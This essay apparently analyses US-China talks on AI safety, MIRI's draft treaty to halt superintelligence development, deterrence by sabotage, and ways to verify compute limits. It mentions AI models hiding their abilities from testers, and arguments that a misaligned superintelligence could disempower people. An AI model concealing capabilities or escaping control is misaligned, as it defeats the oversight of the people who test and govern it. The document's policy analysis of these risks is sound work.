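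Bessent's plan to exchange practices for testing models is on the border between these. The two governments could safely tell each other how many testers they use, how long testers have before release, and how they check that a model is not hiding its abilities. Swapping test questions or full results would be riskier. Results would also reveal how close the race is, which can make competitors less careful.

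MacCarthy and Schonander list harder subjects that the dialogue still has to address, including models whose weights anyone can download, China's access to American models, and whether chip controls are negotiable at all. Talks about test procedures could make progress without settling these subjects, but an agreement to limit development would probably require settling them, since a limit would do little if anyone could download the weights of a model above it.

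### Does either side mean it?

One reason to think China's interest is sincere is that it has a lot to lose. Its government has spent decades making sure it can control information and dissent, and has no obvious reason to welcome software that nobody controls. Chinese officials have also worried that the United States regulates its most advanced models too little, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint. One would expect that worry from a country that thinks an American accident could affect it. Several of China's best-known computer scientists have signed warnings about losing control of AI, and Xi has now used similar language with Trump at two summits.

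But Beijing has good reasons to want talks even if it doubts the danger. The spokesman who welcomed the dialogue in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) also called it integral to a stable relationship with the United States. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China badly needs to stop export controls from escalating and that Trump is Xi's best option for doing so. A country that is behind in a race also gains from almost any rule that slows the leader, and it can learn from talking with the leader's experts.

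People in Beijing have the same suspicions about Washington. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed the Americans wanted to talk because they were afraid of losing their lead. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent has said roughly the same thing.

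Some arguments that Americans use to defend the talks at home must make Chinese officials more nervous. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the talks for the insight they give into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China's decision to send diplomats instead of engineers was part of the problem in Geneva, and Chinese officials who read this have a reason to do the same again.

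Most governments probably have both sincere and tactical motives. The practical question is whether China would keep talking about AI when it had nothing else to gain from the relationship. Its record on climate suggests it might not. In August 2022, China suspended climate and military talks with the United States because of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, although the danger from climate change had not lessened. It resumed the climate talks about three months later.

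The events of November 2026 are slightly more hopeful. The new chip rule gave Beijing an excuse to drop AI from the Shenzhen agenda, but three days later Xi instead asked for more coordination on AI. This is weak evidence that he wanted to cooperate on AI, because he was also trying to keep Trump friendly enough to restrain the officials who had written the rule.

The dialogue is also tied to the trade talks through Bessent and He. They are more senior than the leaders of the Geneva talks, but the link to trade means a dispute over tariffs could end the dialogue too. If the trade truce collapses in January and Chinese officials still attend talks on AI accidents, Washington will have better evidence of their sincerity than Xi's statements at summits. American officials could provide similar evidence by using the incident channel to report an embarrassing failure at an American laboratory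 before the press learns of it.

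## Can dialogue do harm, or come too late?

Dialogue about AI can increase the danger that its organisers want to reduce. Anyone who warns that AI could become powerful enough to threaten humanity also tells the audience that AI could make its owner very powerful, and some listeners are more interested in the power than in the danger. Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, had got many people interested in building human-level AI, had helped DeepMind get funded, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing one of his fiercest critics, but OpenAI's founders did say at the start that they were worried about who would build such systems.

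Guest and colleagues describe three ways in which dialogues on AI safety could do harm, and Founders Pledge adds four risks of unofficial diplomacy in general. Neither list includes false reassurance or delay, which may be worse than any of the harms listed.

| Possible harm | Safeguard | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants spread know-how for building more capable AI | Forbid technical specifics and invite people likely to respect that | No documented case in either list |
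| Warnings make people want powerful AI for themselves | Keep to safety and avoid military uses | Anecdotes, including Altman's |
| Participants lose influence at home | Invite several countries, and people with varied views of the rival | Pugwash |
| Governments gather intelligence | Warn participants that others may report everything | Pugwash |
| Participants make false or exaggerated claims | Demand evidence and debrief participants afterwards | No documented case in either list |
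| A government uses the dialogue for propaganda | Choose organisers who are hard to fool | Soviet attempts to use Pugwash |
| Unofficial talks confuse official ones | Tell the governments what is going on | No documented case in either list |
| Promises give false reassurance | Check promises and prepare for them to fail | Soviet nuclear tests in 1961 |
| Talks put off stronger measures | Set deadlines and keep making laws meanwhile | Perhaps North Korea |

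Guest and colleagues think the spread of know-how is a small risk, because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it, and those who don't will be careful in front of foreign rivals. They still suggest leaving out people who work on the most capable models, unless they are essential to the dialogue. That would also exclude many of the people whose decisions matter most, which seems out of proportion to such a small risk.

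As evidence that warnings raise interest in AI, they report that they and people they know have repeatedly seen it happen, at least temporarily. A case from another field is better documented. In a 1999 memo, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. For AI, most of this damage has probably already happened, because by 2026 presidents and technology executives already know that AI is powerful.

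The Pugwash conferences damaged the reputations of several scientists who attended, because other people thought they were helping the enemy. Inviting more countries could make this less likely, but Guest and colleagues point out that a meeting with more of the world's leading experts could look more biased against China. Of the ten countries that publish the most AI research, India is the only one that is not the United States, China or a clear American ally.

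Founders Pledge notes that intelligence gathering can also do good by helping ideas reach governments faster, as may have happened when the Soviet government spied on Pugwash. False claims are more worrying. A participant who exaggerates a country's progress can convince its rivals that the race is close, which gives them a reason to cut corners on safety. Organisers can ask for evidence, but the best evidence of what a model can do is often information they have told participants not to share.

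### When a promise makes people relax

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. On 1 September 1961, during the talks, the Soviet Union resumed testing and carried out dozens of explosions within about two months. President Kennedy said later that it had been preparing in secret for many months. The Soviet germ weapons programme, which grew after the treaty against such weapons, is a longer-lasting example of a country secretly preparing weapons while appearing to cooperate.

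Mistaken trust can hurt the side that trusts and still benefit everyone else. In the earlier example of two developers, one holds back if it thinks its rival is more than 2/3 likely to do the same. Suppose friendly talks raise its estimate to 80%, but the true chance is 50%. It will hold back and get an average payoff of 1, when racing would have given it 1.5. But there is now a 50% chance that neither developer races. If it had raced, everyone would certainly have faced the danger.

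The more serious harm is probably to people outside the race. Legislators who believe that companies will stop when necessary may not pass a law requiring them to. A legislator who had relied on Anthropic's pledge to pause would have had nothing to replace it when the company dropped it.

Talks can also give one side time to finish what the other wants to prevent. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, three years after six countries began talks about its programme. It might have tested one just as soon without the talks, so the test is weak evidence that they delayed efforts to stop it. Similarly, a slow dialogue about AI causes harmful delay only if governments would otherwise have acted sooner.

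### Thirty months of negotiation

American and Soviet negotiators took about 30 months to agree on the 1972 missile treaty. AI could change a lot in that time. METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. If this task length doubles every four months, as some recent estimates suggest, it would grow about 180-fold in 30 months. At METR's longer-run doubling time of about 196 days, it would grow about 25-fold.

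Suppose that when talks begin, the best AI can do tasks that take a person 16 hours, or two working days. By the time the negotiators signed, the best AI could do tasks that take a person ten weeks at the slower rate of progress, or nearly a year and a half at the faster rate. Either way, the agreement would cover a quite different technology from the one they started discussing.

These figures are much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear measures of success, unlike a lot of real work. A model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for many jobs, and there are few tasks long enough to test the best models. A 180-fold increase in task length also doesn't mean a 180-fold increase in danger. Progress could slow down if developers run short of chips, power or money, or speed up if AI does more of the research. The trend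 can't continue forever, because doubling every four months for nine years, the time it took to negotiate the START treaty on nuclear weapons, would make the tasks an implausible 100 million or more times as long.

Negotiations can also be much faster than the missile talks were. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in about nine months, and the last round of talks on the Partial Test Ban Treaty took less than two weeks. But both came after years of other discussions, so they are evidence for starting early rather than waiting for a crisis.

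A limit on the computing used to train AI can become outdated even if negotiators stick to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the computing needed would fall by a factor of about 16 over 30 months of negotiations. By the end, developers could stay within a limit set on the first day and still train a model that would originally have needed 16 times as much computing. An AI treaty therefore needs a quick way to change its limits, which most treaties lack.

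### The case for a global halt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, whose technical governance team wrote the draft agreement.

The argument for a halt starts from the fact that developers train AI rather than writing its goals in code. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can read the result well enough to know what the system will pursue in a new situation. A system much more capable than people, with different goals, could disempower them to prevent interference or as a side effect of what it was doing. People could not learn from such a failure and try again. The danger would be the same whoever built the system,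 so a halt in one country would only give the others time to catch up. The MIRI team estimates that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years.

The team had precedents for its draft, such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposed a moratorium two years earlier. Its version has these main terms:

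- The United States and China lead the agreement through a council, which can admit other members, and seek to include every country.
- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that chips perform. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
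- Countries also ban research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.
- A country that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender its large clusters of chips, or make them permanently unusable.
- Members enforce the rules with export controls and sanctions at first, and can go as far as using force to stop a superintelligence project.

Under the draft, people could keep using existing AI and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but the limits on training are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the draft allows.

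Some arithmetic helps explain the limit on chips. An H100 in use performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ operations in a month, while 16 would need about five years. But 16 chips would reach 10²², the level at which monitoring is supposed to begin, in about 18 days. Under the draft, it would therefore still be easy to hide a small training run, though hard to hide a big one.

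That is one reason for the ban on research, which is the most controversial term. If methods keep improving, small training runs will eventually be dangerous too. The team expects the ban to be enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, examines how to check compliance with such a ban but leaves open which research the ban should cover. That would be hard to negotiate because a method that makes an AI system cheaper to run may also make the next one cheaper to train.

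The team admits that its plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets and create powers that authoritarians could abuse. It also says the political will for the plan doesn't exist yet.

### Small steps first?

Gradualists reply that countries will not accept terms like these until they trust each other more and agree on the facts, so they should begin with steps that require little of them, such as meetings of experts, shared safety procedures and notice of incidents. Guest and colleagues suggest that even publishing a summary of a meeting could help, since each country might be avoiding precautions because it believes the other won't take any. Bucknall and colleagues give an example from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about the basic design of locks that prevent people from setting off a nuclear weapon without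 permission. The locks made both countries safer, and explaining them didn't reveal how the weapons worked.

History gives some support to this view. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, a binding agreement under which an international authority would control all dangerous work on atomic energy and no country could veto punishments for cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other, and they could not agree even on the order of the steps. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviets wanted the bombs banned first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

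But the history of small steps is not very reassuring either. Negotiators began discussing a ban on nuclear tests in 1958, and a treaty banning all of them opened for signature 38 years later, in 1996. Four large AI summits did not lead to a limit on anyone's AI. If there are only a few years to act, a process that slow will finish too late.

The MIRI team also has good reasons not to wait until the danger is obvious. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train next, which requires much more intrusive inspections. More chips will also have spread to more places by then.

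The two sides disagree less about what to do next than about where to stop. The draft agreement describes a possible route that starts with a declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. It includes a promise not to be first to use AI to attack power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The two countries would then confidentially brief each other once a year on their most important AI systems and give notice before large training runs. Gradualists would support nearly all of this.

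Their main disagreement is whether small measures reduce the danger by themselves. Suppose a halt would remove almost all the risk but has a 2% chance of happening, while a set of small measures would remove a tenth of the risk and has a 40% chance. In expectation, the halt removes about 2% of the risk and the small measures remove 4%. But someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares will think reporting incidents does almost nothing to stop a superintelligence with the wrong goals. For that person, small measures are worth taking only if they make a halt more likely, and they are harmful if they let politicians feel they have done enough.

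For misuse, the gradualists seem to be right, because a safeguard that stops some terrorists is useful even if it doesn't stop all of them. For loss of control, whether they are right depends on how hard it is to give AI the right goals, which experts disagree about. That uncertainty supports preparing for a halt more strongly than it supports starting one immediately. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose preparing an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments stop AI development. They want a halt, but argue that people who doubt the need for one should still want to be able to stop. This seems right to the extent that the switch is cheap and hard to abuse.

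### Threats instead of trust

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states can restrain each other without trust. They expect that if one state were about to gain a decisive lead in AI, a rival would sabotage its project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. If every state knows this, none has much reason to seek such a lead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

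Deterrence is appealing because it relies on self-interest. A state doesn't have to believe a rival's promises if it can see what the rival is doing and stop it. But deterrence works only if states can do both. Suppose a state values winning the race as much as it fears having its project destroyed, so it will try to win if its chance of being stopped is below 50%. If rivals have a 90% chance of noticing the attempt, and a 90% chance of sabotaging it if they do, they will stop it 81% of the time. If both chances fall to 60%, they will stop it only 36% of the time, so the state will go ahead.

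Barnett and Scher worry that the threat of sabotage may not keep rival AI projects in check. Rivals can probably see and disrupt projects that need many thousands of advanced chips, but may not be able to if new methods need fewer. Security would also have to keep out terrorists but not foreign governments. Developers who protect their model weights properly, as almost everybody wants them to, would weaken the threat. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in a world that relies on this threat as high, and the risk of losing control of AI as medium, which is lower than in an outright race.

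States would also have trouble deciding what counts as a bid for dominance. Nuclear explosions are unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a large training run may produce a system that its developer considers ordinary but a rival considers threatening. A fire at a data centre might also look like sabotage. So deterrence requires communication too, as it did between the nuclear superpowers, which set up a hotline despite having thousands of warheads. Rivals have to tell each other what would provoke an attack.

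Deterrence may already have some effect, because governments know that others could attack their data centres. But relying on it gives states a reason to hide their work, which would make a later treaty harder to verify.

### How to check a promise about AI

A country checking a rival's promise needs to know whether the work the rival admits to is allowed, and whether the rival is doing other work in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six kinds of check that could each provide evidence by itself: security features in chips, devices that record the data moving between chips, sensors that measure things such as power, programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. A cheat would have to defeat all six at once. The study covers work that uses thousands of chips for months, so it is less informative about the small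 runs that might eventually become dangerous.

| What a rival wants to know | What could be used now | What still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Sales records, inspectors who count chips, cameras | Chips that report their location and resist tampering |
| What is a known data centre doing? | Power use and cloud providers' records, if the operator cooperates | Meters and sensors that work when it doesn't |
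| What did a training run do? | Interviews and company records | Re-running parts of it without exposing secrets |
| Is anyone hiding a project? | Whistleblowers, intelligence and satellite images | Ways to find small, scattered groups of chips |

Counting chips is the easiest part of verifying an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They suggest tracking chips from the factory instead of searching the world for secret data centres, which is practical because few factories make advanced chips. Chips that companies have already sold would be harder to find.

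Servers could also verify roughly where a chip is. A server sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. For a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years.

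*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), which supports a law on tracking chips, reports that engineers have already demonstrated the tracking method on H100s. The weak point is the secret key that a chip uses to sign its answers, because anyone who extracts it can send signed answers from another location.

The Chip Security Act would require Nvidia and other companies to build location verification into their chips before exporting them. American lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). They wanted to stop chips from being smuggled into China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes this task as almost impossible for the small American agency responsible. Two months after the bill was introduced, Chinese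 regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips had tracking or remote shutdown features. The same technology could support a treaty, but a rival is unlikely to trust it if one country designs it alone and uses it to enforce export controls.

### Seeing what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what people use them for. Training and answering questions can use the same chips, but they need different connections. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip that is answering a question mostly sends out words. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest allowing fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones to anything outside it. The group could still run a chatbot but would be of little use in a large training run. This needs only small changes to existing equipment, but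 it will become less useful as developers learn to train over slow connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over the ordinary internet.

Sensors could monitor chips from the outside. In a November 2026 experiment reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to one chip's power supply and recorded the current while the chip was idle or answering questions. A program then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. It detected all 188 episodes in which the chip briefly switched to hidden training, usually within seconds, although it had no examples of training to learn from.

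This is promising, but the model was tiny by modern standards, and the experiment did not test an operator who adjusts his methods to fool the detector. The method can also fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model during the original recordings. The detector also raised one false alarm in about nine hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

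Inspectors could confirm what a training run did by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model as training went on, along with a record of the data and code. Inspectors would pick some stretches at random, run them again, and see whether they got from one saved copy to the next. They would not need to repeat much, because if 5% of the stretches in a long record are false, checking 60 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But nobody has built a data centre suitable for these checks. Both the developer and its rival would have to consider it secure, since the developer will not hand its model to the rival and the rival will not trust the developer's computers.

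Inspectors would then add up the work they had confirmed and compare it with what the chips could have done. Even a small gap would matter, because 4% of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 H100s could train a model above MIRI's limit in about ten weeks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster. This would give inspectors evidence to start from, but they would still have to work out whether the recorded activity was allowed.

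### People who would tell

Whistleblowers need no new technology, and they may know about projects that no inspector has found. A whistleblower programme would need to give them a way to report to someone outside their own government and protect them from that government afterwards. Baker and colleagues think such programmes are ready to use, but that nobody knows how well they would work because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart expect such programmes to be effective.

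If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, there is an 87% chance that somebody will. If only 20 know, the chance is 18%. But people's decisions aren't independent when they all fear the same secret police. The Soviet germ weapons programme had a huge staff, yet Western governments learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Whistleblowers are therefore probably better at exposing violations in the United States than in China. Chinese negotiators may not see an offer to rely on them as much of a concession, or American negotiators may refuse it as one-sided.

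### What dialogue can build

The most useful methods for a treaty are also among the least ready. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips and found that the ones available now, such as export controls and inspections, mostly don't show what a training run did. Methods that would show this, such as meters inside chips, need research. He cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. These are one author's ratings of other people's estimates, but even the shortest total, five and a half years, is more than twice as long as the missile talks took. If governments wait for an agreement before they start on the hardware, it will be late even if they reach the agreement in time.

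Scientists can begin work on verification before their governments agree on anything. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement may be politically possible only if countries can verify it, and find that near-term research and policy can improve the prospects. The UN's scientific advisers have also taken up the subject, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. Developing verification methods together is a better reason for dialogue than a general hope that talking builds trust. If one country invents a method alone, the other may suspect a trap, but scientists who have built a sensor together can each tell their own government how it works.

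Bucknall and colleagues argue that such joint work is fairly safe, because measuring how much computing a training run used does not help anyone train a better model. Inspectors could still learn about a data centre's security. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws, to stop a participant from hiding one that would later let its country cheat. A pilot project in one ordinary data centre would be a sensible start and would show how many false alarms inspectors can expect.

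Dialogue can also settle questions that engineers can't, such as what counts as a new training run, who may enter a data centre at short notice, and how much unexplained computing is too much. Without agreed answers, people will argue over what a sensor reading means.

Verification does not force anyone to comply. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A country that left an AI agreement with 100,000 H100s could pass MIRI's limit in about seven hours and train a model a hundred times over the limit in a month, long before sanctions could have much effect. To prevent this, the MIRI team suggests the United States and China could install shut-off switches in each other's chip clusters, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that lets others turn off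 their computers, and they may accept one only if they fear the AI more than each other.
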